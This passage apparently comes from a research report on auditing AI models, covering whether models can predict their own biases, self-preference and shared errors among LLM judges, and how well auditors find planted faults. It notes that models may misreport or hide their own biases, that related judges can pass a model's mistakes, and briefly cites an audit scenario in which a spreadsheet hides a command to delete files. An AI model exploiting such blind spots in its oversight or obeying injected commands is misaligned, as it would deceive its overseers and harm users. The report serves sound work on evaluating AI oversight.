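Zeng and colleagues also give an example in which the behaviour was fairly stable but the predictions still failed. Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than 4 times as much, so Alex weighs 4 × 125 − 2 = 498 pounds and together they weigh 623. The edit added a note that Alex's recorded weight "in this dataset" was 497 pounds, which would make the total 622.

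| Model | Answered 622 after the edit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9 of 10 runs | No change |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 of 10 runs | No change |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 runs | No change |

All three models identified the contradiction when making their predictions and predicted that they would rely on the calculation rather than the note, but only Claude Opus 4.7 usually did. The identical predictions suggest that the models were describing how a careful solver should behave rather than predicting their own behaviour.

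Claude Opus 4.7 made similar mistakes elsewhere. When a prompt told it to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested, it ignored the instruction in all five samples, but then picked it as the part of the prompt that most affected its answer. In another case, it predicted that a warning to assume malicious intent would be the edit most likely to make it refuse a request. The warning had no effect, but an edit asking for a particular data format led to one refusal in five.

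These are failures the researchers selected as examples, so they don't show how common the pattern is. But the pattern would be a serious problem in a bias audit. Almost any model's description of a good loan officer will leave out religious favouritism, so a screener that describes a good loan officer instead of itself will report no religious bias whether or not it has one.

### Training models to predict themselves

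Zeng and colleagues next trained three open models on self-modelling questions, rewarding predictions that matched the models' behaviour. Average skill rose for all three, but the results were much weaker on the question closest to an auditor's, whether an edit would change the answer:

| Model | Average skill, before → after | Flip decision skill, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.007 → 0.092 | −0.107 → −0.003 |
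| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 → 0.120 | −0.068 → −0.089 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.080 → 0.127 | 0.082 → −0.027 |

After training on all the tasks together, no model did better than the dummy predictor on flip decisions, and two did worse than before.

Much of the average gain also came from formatting. The benchmark gives no credit for a reply that a program cannot read, and GPT-OSS-20B sometimes ran out of space before answering. Zeng and colleagues estimate that better predictions accounted for 88% of the improvement in Qwen3-8B's raw score, but only 45% for Llama and 38% for GPT-OSS-20B. The rest came from the models producing readable answers more often.

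### Why a model might know its own biases

There is an intuitive argument that a model should do better than this. It produces its own biases, so it should be in the best position to report them. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The bias comes from the model's own processing.
2. Information about the bias is available to the model when it answers a question about itself.
3. The model uses this information instead of guessing.
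4. Nothing distorts the answer.

The first premise is true but less useful than it seems, because a bias is a pattern across many decisions and the model makes them one at a time. In the earlier example of 1,000 matched pairs, 90 decisions changed with the applicant's religion, and the approval rate shifted by 3 percentage points. A screener that predicted "no change" for every pair would be right 910 times, but its predictions would not reveal the bias. An auditor should therefore also ask the screener about the overall pattern, such as which group it approves more often.

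### Reports of planted preferences

The best evidence for the second premise comes from preferences that researchers deliberately trained into models. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, models learned from examples to make risky or cautious economic choices. They could then describe this tendency, although none of the examples described it.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could report more detailed preferences. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight from −100 to +100, and the character always chose the option with the higher weighted total. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character, without showing the models the weights.

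Researchers estimated the weights that the models had learned from the models' new choices, then asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not been trained on the example choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats cannot explain the result. After the researchers trained the models to report the weights for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to about 0.75. This training also improved the models' reports about preferences they already had.

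This is encouraging for audits, because a bias in a loan screener resembles a weight on an attribute. But a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights (0.54² ≈ 0.29). Many of the planted preferences were strong, while the loan screener's religious bias changed approvals by only a few points. A model may also be less willing to report a religious bias than Macbeth's preferences about ceilings.

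Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether their models introspected. The training that planted a preference may also have taught the model to report that preference without examining how it decides. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that, in the introspection tests it examined, a simple statistical predictor that saw only the input did as well as the model, so the model's success did not require information about its internal workings.

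### Comparing a model with an outside predictor

If a model has inside information about itself, it should predict its own behaviour better than an outsider that has only records of that behaviour. Binder and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and training a second on records of the first model's behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model did, which suggests that it had information missing from the records.

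Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model need not have insight into the reasons for a decision to predict it. The model could work out its answer internally and then report some feature of it, such as whether it would approve a loan. This would help an auditor who wanted to know whether a decision would change, but it would not explain why.

Zeng and colleagues did not consistently find the same advantage. A Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model could, perhaps because Qwen was more capable to begin with. But when they compared Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B, after training on the flip rate task, each model had the higher skill on its own behaviour:

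| Predictor | Skill on Qwen3-8B's behaviour | Skill on GPT-OSS-20B's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.129 | 0.085 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.067 | 0.125 |

General ability cannot explain this pattern, because neither model is the better predictor in both columns. Similarity between models might explain it. Song and colleagues tested models on linguistic judgements and found that they predict similar models better than dissimilar ones. Every model is most similar to itself, and in these tests models had no advantage in predicting themselves beyond what that similarity explained.

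Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, and attributes this to each model's access to the concepts it has learned. But he does not think the prediction results show that models are aware of their own processing. The disagreement is partly about what should count as privileged access. An auditor can avoid much of it by testing whether a different model predicts the target's behaviour just as well. If it does, the auditor has no reason to trust the target's self-report over the other model's prediction.

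A model can also report accurately on itself by using clues available to anyone. In one experiment, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly judged whether its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, was high or low. Later work found that the judgement followed the style of the sentence rather than the actual setting. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models are no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues more generally that accurate answers alone can rarely establish introspection, and calls for evidence about the internal process that produces them.

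Lindsey sought such evidence by changing the model's internals. In a method called concept injection, a researcher adds the pattern of internal activity associated with a concept and asks the model whether it detects anything unusual. Someone who sees only the prompt cannot know about the injection. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) treats this as a demonstration of privileged access, and it is probably the strongest evidence for introspection described here. But detecting a disturbance that a researcher has just added is very different from reporting a slight preference acquired in training, so the result is only limited evidence that models can report their own biases.

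### Counterfactuals that miss the boundary

The third premise is that the model uses the information available to it. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* using counterfactual explanations. For example, a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease might explain that it would have predicted a low risk if the patient's blood pressure had been 110 instead of 135. Such an explanation should be valid, meaning that the change does reverse the prediction, and minimal, because a much larger change than necessary would reveal little about how the model decides.

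Finding the smallest change is usually impractical because there are too many possible inputs. Mayne and colleagues used three simple tasks with two to four attributes each, such as predicting from age and education whether someone earns more than $50,000. They ran seven models on every combination of values, up to 1,936 per task, so that for any prediction they could look up the nearest combination that reversed it.

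When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, nearly all answers were valid, but the changes were far too large. To explain what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 described the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the share of valid answers fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, the models found the smallest valid change only 15% of the time.

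Faulty arithmetic cannot explain o3's failures, because the model measured distances perfectly in a separate test. Unstable predictions were not the main problem either. When the researchers reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording.

In its written reasoning on 30 examples from the house-price task, another model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, never tried to predict its own decision and often treated the decision as if some other model had made it. Telling it to predict its own decision raised the share of valid answers only from 21% to 23%. Mayne and colleagues suggest that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

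This is strong evidence against the third premise for these models, especially since the models Christian and Mazor tested also failed to answer as if they did not know an applicant's race and gender. Newer models might do better, but neither Mayne and colleagues nor Zeng and colleagues found that more capable models were reliably better at predicting their own behaviour.

The fourth premise is doubtful too. Models' written reasoning often omits factors that influenced their decisions. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* describes evidence that a model may suppress information about its internal state, even though that information can still be detected in the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Training a model to give fair-minded answers may also teach it to describe itself as fair-minded, whether or not its decisions are fair.

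### Self-reports as input to an audit

A model's report about itself can be useful even if it is often wrong and does not come from introspection. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how well language models predict another model's behaviour with and without that model's explanation of an earlier answer. The explanations raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, and the best ones corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

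Zeng and colleagues gave an auditor the target model's self-reports in 100 scenarios, using a modified version of Petri. Before each audit, the target answered three questions about the scenario: what it was unsure about, what it might miss, and what could push it into doing something it shouldn't. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the answers before planning its tests. The target kept no memory of the questions, and the judge scored the conversation without seeing the report.

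The auditor drew slightly worse behaviour from the Llama and Qwen models when it had the reports. But the differences were mostly within the margin of error, and Zeng and colleagues do not claim a clear benefit. A second judge found that about half of the untrained models' reports had predicted a failure that then occurred. This probably overstates the reports' accuracy, because the auditor used most of them to design its attacks, which made the predicted failures more likely.

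One scenario, involving a spreadsheet with a hidden command to delete files, shows how a self-report might help. A version of GPT-OSS-20B trained to propose edits scored 2 out of 10 for concerning behaviour without a self-report and 9 with one. The original model scored 1 both times, although its self-report also described a plausible weakness. A single case is weak evidence, especially when the average effect was so small. Zeng and colleagues also warn that the same information could help an outside attacker.

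For the loan screener, self-reports are best used to suggest hypotheses. The lender could ask the screener which details might sway its decisions and add the answers to the list of attributes for matched-pair testing. If this added ten attributes to the 84 that reached the testing stage for Claude Sonnet 4, the Bonferroni threshold would fall only from about 0.00060 to 0.00053. The lender could also ask other models the same question, since they may predict the screener's behaviour just as well and might suggest different attributes.

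An item should stay on the list even if the screener predicts it will have no effect. If the screener predicts that religion makes no difference and the matched pairs show that it does, the lender has found a bias it would have missed by relying on the prediction.

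## Self-preference and shared mistakes

When a program cannot score the target's answers, an audit depends on its judge, which is often the target itself or a close relative.

Suppose a bank has one language model write letters explaining its loan decisions, and a fresh copy of the same model grade them. The copy might give these letters higher marks than equally good letters from another model. This tendency of a judge to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants is called self-preference. The writer and the judge might also make a shared error, a mistake that neither flags because both make it. For example, if both misunderstand the same lending rule, the judge might pass a letter that misstates it.

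Self-preference and shared mistakes can occur separately. Even without self-preference, a judge that has the rule wrong would accept the misstated version, whichever model wrote the letter. Hiding the writer's name might reduce favouritism, but it cannot correct the judge's mistake about the rule.

### When a high mark is deserved

Counting how often a judge picks its own answer is a poor measure of self-preference, because a strong model's answers may deserve to win. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer medical questions and then rank all eight answers. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above a competitor's in 99.4% of comparisons, but the eight judges together also ranked its answers first by a wide margin, so most of that figure probably reflects merit. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, preferred its own answer in only 18.8% of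 comparisons, but its answers were the weakest of the eight, and it still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

Measuring self-preference therefore requires a separate estimate of how good the answers are. Three studies from 2026 estimated this in different ways and reached different conclusions.

### Swapping one wrong answer for another

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, January 2026) examined cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than the competing answer. Earlier studies counted every vote for the judge's own answer in these cases as bias. But a judge that failed a maths problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution. If it guesses, it will vote for its own wrong answer half the time and appear to have a strong self-preference.

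To control for this, the researchers found other models that had failed the same question, put their answers in place of the judge's own, and asked the judge again:

self-preference = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

On a set of competition maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54.1% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers a 34.1% chance, a self-preference of 20.0 percentage points. Llama 3.2 3B gave its own wrong answers a 30.6% chance and other models' wrong answers a 35.7% chance, so its apparent self-preference disappeared.

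Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, in 37,448 comparisons. The control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. This is a strong objection to the old measure, but not to the existence of self-preference. The percentage is so high partly because the old measure was crude. Under it, a judge that guessed every time would show 50% self-preference, and the control would remove all of that.

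What remained was also concentrated in the larger models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the self-preference of the Qwen2.5 models rose with size:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Self-preference (points) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 10.3 |
| 14 | 12.9 |
| 32 | 17.1 |
| 72 | 19.3 |

The last row is based on only 50 wrong answers because larger models make fewer mistakes. Still, the pattern is a reason not to apply the 89.6% figure to current judges, which are far more capable than the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4 models in the study.

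### Choosing between answers of equal quality

The April study, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* by Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), looked for pairs of answers that deserved the same score. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

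Each model then chose between its own answer and an equal one, twice, with the order reversed the second time. The researchers counted a choice only if the model picked its own answer both times. As a baseline, they measured how often the model firmly chose a designated answer when both came from other models. Three of the twenty show the range:

| Judge | Chose own answer | Baseline | Difference (points) |
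|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. A developer therefore has to measure each judge's preference rather than assume that it favours its own answers.

Subtracting the baseline, as Yang and colleagues define it, cannot remove a judge's general preferences, such as a taste for long answers, though they argue that it removes these too. Their baseline counts every pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer in turn as the designated one, so it is always half the rate of firm choices, whatever the judge prefers. A judge that always picked the longer answer would have a baseline of 50%. If its own answers were always the longest, it would choose them 100%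 of the time and show a self-preference of 50 points, even though authorship played no part in its choices.

Either cause gives the judge's own answers an undeserved advantage, so the distinction matters little to a lender choosing a judge. It matters more to a developer trying to fix the problem, because controlling for length would help with only one cause.

The researchers also tried to reduce the bias by having the judge pick a winner separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority, instead of asking for one overall winner. Across four models with strong self-preference, this reduced the effect by an average of 31.5%, but the reduction was 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat and averaged less than 20% for the other three. Asking judges to explain their reasoning before deciding sometimes made the bias slightly worse, and Roytburg and colleagues also found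 that asking for reasoning had inconsistent effects.

### Medical answers with the names removed

Ansari and colleagues, whose study appeared in the autumn, used newer and stronger models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. The models answered 620 questions that American doctors had asked while treating patients. Each model then ranked the eight answers to every question, in random order and without names. The main measure compares how different judges rank the same answer:

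self-preference = average position from the other seven judges − position from the answer's own model

If the other judges put an answer fifth on average and its own model put it third, the self-preference is 2 positions. The average was 1.22 positions, and all eight models favoured themselves:

| Judge | Self-preference (positions) | Average position of its answers, all judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 4.30 |
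| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 3.37 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 3.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 1.89 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.73 | 6.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 4.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | 4.39 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.32 | 6.99 |

Self-preference persisted when the names were hidden. When the researchers revealed them for 200 questions, it fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. The judges were evidently responding to something in the answers, such as their style or the kind of evidence they cite. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference. In 200 simulated consultations with patients, the effect was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions.

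Poor judging, which Roytburg and colleagues proposed as the explanation for most of the older results, can explain only part of this self-preference. A judge that ranks at random places every answer at position 4.5 on average, the middle of the ranking. The judges as a group placed the Qwen models' answers near the bottom, so random ranking would move those answers up, and the two Qwen judges could seem to favour themselves just by judging badly. But the two GPT models showed the largest self-preference, even though their answers ranked above the middle and random ranking would have moved them down.

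It is also possible that a GPT judge was right about its own answers and the other judges were wrong. The physicians' review that could settle this was incomplete when the study appeared. But the eight judges cannot all have been right, because on average they preferred their own answer in 65% of comparisons. If every ranking were correct, that average would be 50%, since each win for one model's answer is a loss for another's.

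The three studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Much of the self-preference reported in older work came from a faulty measure, and some models score their own answers lower. But several strong judges do favor their own answers, and removing names is not enough to stop this.

### Anthropic grades Claude with Claude

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude*, a test of political even-handedness. The test used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair approached a contested topic once from the left and once from the right, and a grader judged whether the model being tested had engaged with both requests equally well. The main grader, Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the six models tested.

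The scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Strong self-preference would probably have put the Claude models at the top. In the April study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to prefer other models' answers, although that study's requests were not about politics.

Anthropic also repeated the grading with Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94% of individual cases and with GPT-5 on 92%, while human raters agreed with each other on 85%. Across the targets, the scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 correlated at 0.86.

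These checks make a large distortion unlikely, but they could miss a small one. Suppose a second grader scored the two Claude models 5 points lower each and gave every other model the same score. The Claude models would drop from just behind the leaders to about level with GPT-5, yet the correlation between the two graders would still be 0.98, because Llama 4's much lower score largely determines it. It would be more informative to use Ansari and colleagues' method and compare the scores Claude gave the Claude models with those outside graders gave the same answers.

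High agreement between graders could also come from a shared error. If Claude's training gave it a slightly slanted idea of neutral wording, it would write answers in that wording and then grade them as neutral. GPT-5 might have learned the same idea from similar text, and the two models would then agree with each other more often than people do.

### How often both models miss

Suppose the target's answer and the judge's verdict are each wrong in 10% of cases. If the errors are independent, the judge accepts a wrong answer in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. If the two models err on exactly the same cases, the judge accepts all of the target's wrong answers, which make up 10% of cases.

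Most real pairs of models fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula, in which p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors:

P(both err) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With both error rates at 10%, this becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ. The correlation also determines how much a pass from the judge is worth:

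| Correlation of errors | Wrong answers that pass, as a share of all cases | Share of passed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

In the last row, the judge passes everything, so an answer that has passed is no more likely to be right than an unchecked one. The judge is still right 90% of the time, so a judge's accuracy alone cannot show how well it will catch a particular target's mistakes.

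Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much the errors of more than 350 models overlapped. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models that picked at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

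Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend towards more similar mistakes as models become more capable. Their measure corrects for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree by chance on at least 81% of questions. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

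Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to it, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% right against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

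Shared errors alone could produce this pattern, though it looks like favouritism towards related models and the paper compares it to interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own answer, so it will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. Removing a model from the list of those it judges does not remove the bias, because related and similar models are still on the list.

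### Claims that cannot both be true

Measuring shared errors normally requires the right answers, which an auditor often lacks. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that some exist without them. They pair each claim with its logical complement, so that exactly one of the two is true:

- Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two.
- Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two.

Each model judges the claims separately. A model that accepts both has made a mistake, which anyone can see without knowing arithmetic. If two models both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, even if we don't know which one it is. The share of pairs of claims on which this happens is therefore a lower bound on how often the two models accept the same false claim.

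Contradictions do not expose every shared error, because two models that both reject the true claim and accept the false one look just like two models that are both right. In the paper's illustration, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. The test proves these 6 shared errors but cannot detect the other 4.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families of related models. The models tended to answer "yes" too readily, which produces many contradictions. After the researchers corrected for this, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the models' shared errors, depending on the dataset. On the hardest dataset, typically 37% of the answers two models agreed on were false, and the researchers could use the test to prove, without labels, that at least 11% were false.

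The researchers also used simple classifiers, fitted to labelled examples, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the classifiers were more accurate. Their errors overlapped at least as much as those in the models' written answers.

A lender could use complement pairs to check how a judge reads loan files, by asking whether an applicant's income is above $50,000 and, separately, whether it is $50,000 or less. The wording has to be exact. If the second claim were "below $50,000", both claims would be false for someone who earns exactly that amount, and the guarantee that one of them is true would fail. A low rate of contradictions is also only weak evidence that the judge is accurate, because if a model has learned to answer consistently, most of its remaining errors will be consistent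 ones, which the test cannot detect.

### Auditors from the same developer and from another

To compare auditors directly, Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, used computer programs, which have the advantage that hidden tests can show whether they work. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the programs. Of those that passed the tests it could see, 110 failed the hidden ones, and Dong compared these with 150 that passed both. Two models then reviewed each program eight times: GPT-5.6 Terra, from another developer, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same developer as the writer. The comparison came out differently depending on which objections counted:

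| Objections counted | Auditor | Faulty programs flagged | Working programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious enough to block the program | GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Serious enough to block the program | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Any | GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| Any | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.1% | 34.0% |

Most of the gap in the upper half, where an auditor from the same developer appears nearly useless, is not due to shared blind spots. The lower half shows that Claude Sonnet 4.6 objected to more of the faulty programs than GPT-5.6 Terra did, but rarely called its objections serious.

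This could reflect leniency towards a related model's work or a general tendency to block less. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the programs, so distinguishing the two explanations would require the same two auditors to review programs by an OpenAI model. The auditors also ran with different randomness settings, which affects how much they gain from repeated readings. For such reasons, Dong describes the results as differences between whole set-ups, not as evidence of self-preference.

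Other results in the paper support this caution. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its own scientific programs, the share of faulty programs it flagged was 46.9 percentage points lower than GPT-5.6 Terra's, but it also flagged fewer of the working ones (27.3% against 68.7%). When it checked tables of measurements that no model had written, it flagged 67 of 140 clean tables, while GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 4. A model may therefore object too little in one task and far too much in another, regardless of who produced the work.

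Some apparent shared errors may result from incomplete instructions rather than failures by the auditors. Auditors from the first three model families that Dong tried all missed the same 57 of the 110 faulty programs in every reading. Two models that later reviewed these cases agreed that, in 44 of them, the instructions did not specify the behaviour that the hidden tests required.

### Why a relative's clean report is weak evidence

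The general case against relying on a relative does not depend on favouritism. It can be set out in four steps:

1. A clean report is evidence that a fault is absent only if the auditor would probably have flagged the fault had it been there.
2. Many of a model's faults come from its training data, its training methods or the tools it relies on.
3. A close relative shares much of this background.
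4. So where the target has a fault, a close relative is more likely to miss it than its overall accuracy suggests.

The first step is hard to dispute, since an auditor that would have given a clean report in any case provides no information. The second is true of many faults but not all. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) recounts a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote 27 versions of a program. The versions shared no code, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Some inputs are hard, and an unrelated auditor may get those wrong too.

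The third step depends on how closely the checking model is related to the target. A fresh copy shares everything the target learned, while a sibling may have been trained quite differently. Kim and colleagues and Gorbett and colleagues both found that errors overlap more within model families, which supports the direction of the last step, but the difference is modest. In one of the two analyses by Gorbett and colleagues, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them. The argument is therefore a good reason to discount a clean report from a related model, but a much weaker reason to trust one from an unrelated model.

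Ghanem and Al-Bander also show why extra copies do not solve the problem. They borrow a model from reliability engineering, in which some failures have a common cause that disables every component at once. If γ is the chance that a shared weakness makes the target and all its relatives miss a fault, and q is each auditor's chance of missing it otherwise, then k related auditors all miss it with probability

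γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

With γ at 5% and q at 10%, one auditor misses 14.5% of faults, two miss about 6%, and three miss about 5.1%. Adding more copies can't bring the figure below 5%. An auditor that doesn't share the weakness could, but the model assumes its errors are independent, and Knight and Leveson's result suggests they wouldn't be.

### How much a mixed panel helps

A panel of models from several developers can catch faults that one model misses, but in one small test, two of the four models each did as well alone as the whole panel. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (Calboreanu, 2026) describes the test, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each searched a 114-line set of instructions for five planted faults, three times. The OpenAI and Google models found all five in every run. Grok 4.3 missed one fault in every run, and Claude Opus 4.8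 missed a different one in a single run. Calboreanu limits the conclusion to this one test document.

Evidence from harder tasks is less encouraging. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), Ren, Zhai and colleagues looked for solutions to science problems that reached the right answer by an invalid shortcut, such as guessing and checking. On 300 solutions labelled by experts, a single judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the experts 71.6% of the time, and a panel of models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed 75.4%. The panel also had improved instructions, so not all of the gain came from mixing developers. The panel still missed 39% of the shortcuts that the experts had found.

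No model on this panel could judge its own solutions. When Ren and colleagues dropped that rule, agreement with the experts rose to 77.7%. The rule had left only two judges for each solution, and both had to object before the panel flagged it. Dropping the rule therefore added a vote as well as a possible bias, so the higher agreement does not show that the models were impartial about their own work. The researchers kept the rule anyway because it made comparisons between the models fairer.

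Adding more judges brings diminishing returns when their errors are correlated. Ghanem and Al-Bander express this as the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In a study by Kohli, nine judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent judges. By the formula for effective sample size, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between judges. With that correlation, a hundred judges would carry about as much information as 2.3 independent ones.

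Gorbett and colleagues tested whether two models from different families are less likely to accept the same false claim. With one way of reading the models' internals, the rate was 9.8% for pairs from the same family and 8.9% for mixed pairs. With another, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The models judged fixed claims, and errors may overlap more when one model judges another's writing. The formula for shared errors shows why mixing families does so little. If both models err on 10% of cases, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the rate of shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving the judge's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 lowers it to 2.9%. A more accurate judge from the same family can therefore be a better choice than an unrelated one.

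A panel also raises more false alarms if a single objection is enough to flag an answer. When Dong pooled twenty readings from three model families, the share of faulty programs flagged rose to 48.2%, but the share of working programs flagged also rose, to 36.0%.

Combining a model with a different kind of check worked better in another of Dong's tests, on 280 tables of scientific measurements. Half had planted faults, such as swapped columns or mixed units. An ordinary program that checked each table against its documentation found 92 of the 140 faulty tables, and GPT-5.6 Terra found 65. Together they found 112, because they often caught different faults. The model also flagged 4 clean tables, and the program flagged none, so the combination raised 4 false alarms.

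## Measuring how well an auditor finds faults

Dong could report that GPT-5.6 Terra found 65 of 140 faulty tables only because Dong had put the faults there and had left another 140 tables alone. A test like this gives two rates:

sensitivity = faults the auditor finds / all faults present

false-alarm rate = fault-free targets the auditor flags / all fault-free targets

GPT-5.6 Terra's sensitivity was 65/140 (46%), and its false-alarm rate was 4/140 (3%). Both figures matter because an auditor that flagged every table would find every fault but would also raise a false alarm on every table without one.

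An ordinary audit provides neither. Suppose an auditor reports 12 biases in the loan screener and matched pairs confirm 9 of them. The lender now knows that three-quarters of the reports were right. But sensitivity is 9 divided by the number of biases the screener really has, which nobody knows. It is 90% if there are 10 biases and 10% if there are 90. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires a screener known to have no biases, and no model trained on real lending data is guaranteed to be free of them.

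In principle, researchers can estimate the total number of biases from the overlap between two auditors' lists, using a method ecologists use to count fish. If one auditor finds 9 biases, another finds 8, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 9 × 8 / 6 = 12. But this assumes that the auditors miss biases independently. If they share blind spots, their lists overlap more, so the estimate is too low and both auditors seem to have found a larger share of the biases than they have. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a known number of faults, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with their 80 planted cases.

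### Hidden flaws in clinical models

Two studies from November 2026 applied this method to models that predict a patient's risk. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), Liu and Yang simulated groups of 20,000 patients with bleeding around the brain and trained small neural networks to predict who would die within a month. The records included ten invented laboratory values, so that medical knowledge could not help the auditor. In some groups, they made these values affect the risk of death. For example, the risk rose once the third value passed 6. In the control groups, none of the values had any effect.

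The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could run calculations on the network. It had to write a simple formula that reproduced the network's predictions. Under rules fixed in advance, a planted relationship counted as found if the formula included it in the right direction and with at least half its true strength. On a control network, the result counted as a false alarm if the formula included a relationship at either of the planting locations with a strength of 0.5 log-odds or more.

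GPT-6 Astra found the planted relationship in all 39 runs and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on control networks. With so few control runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 15%. It did equally well when it could read the network's internal numbers and when it could only get predictions from it, so a hospital could commission such an audit without the vendor handing over the model.

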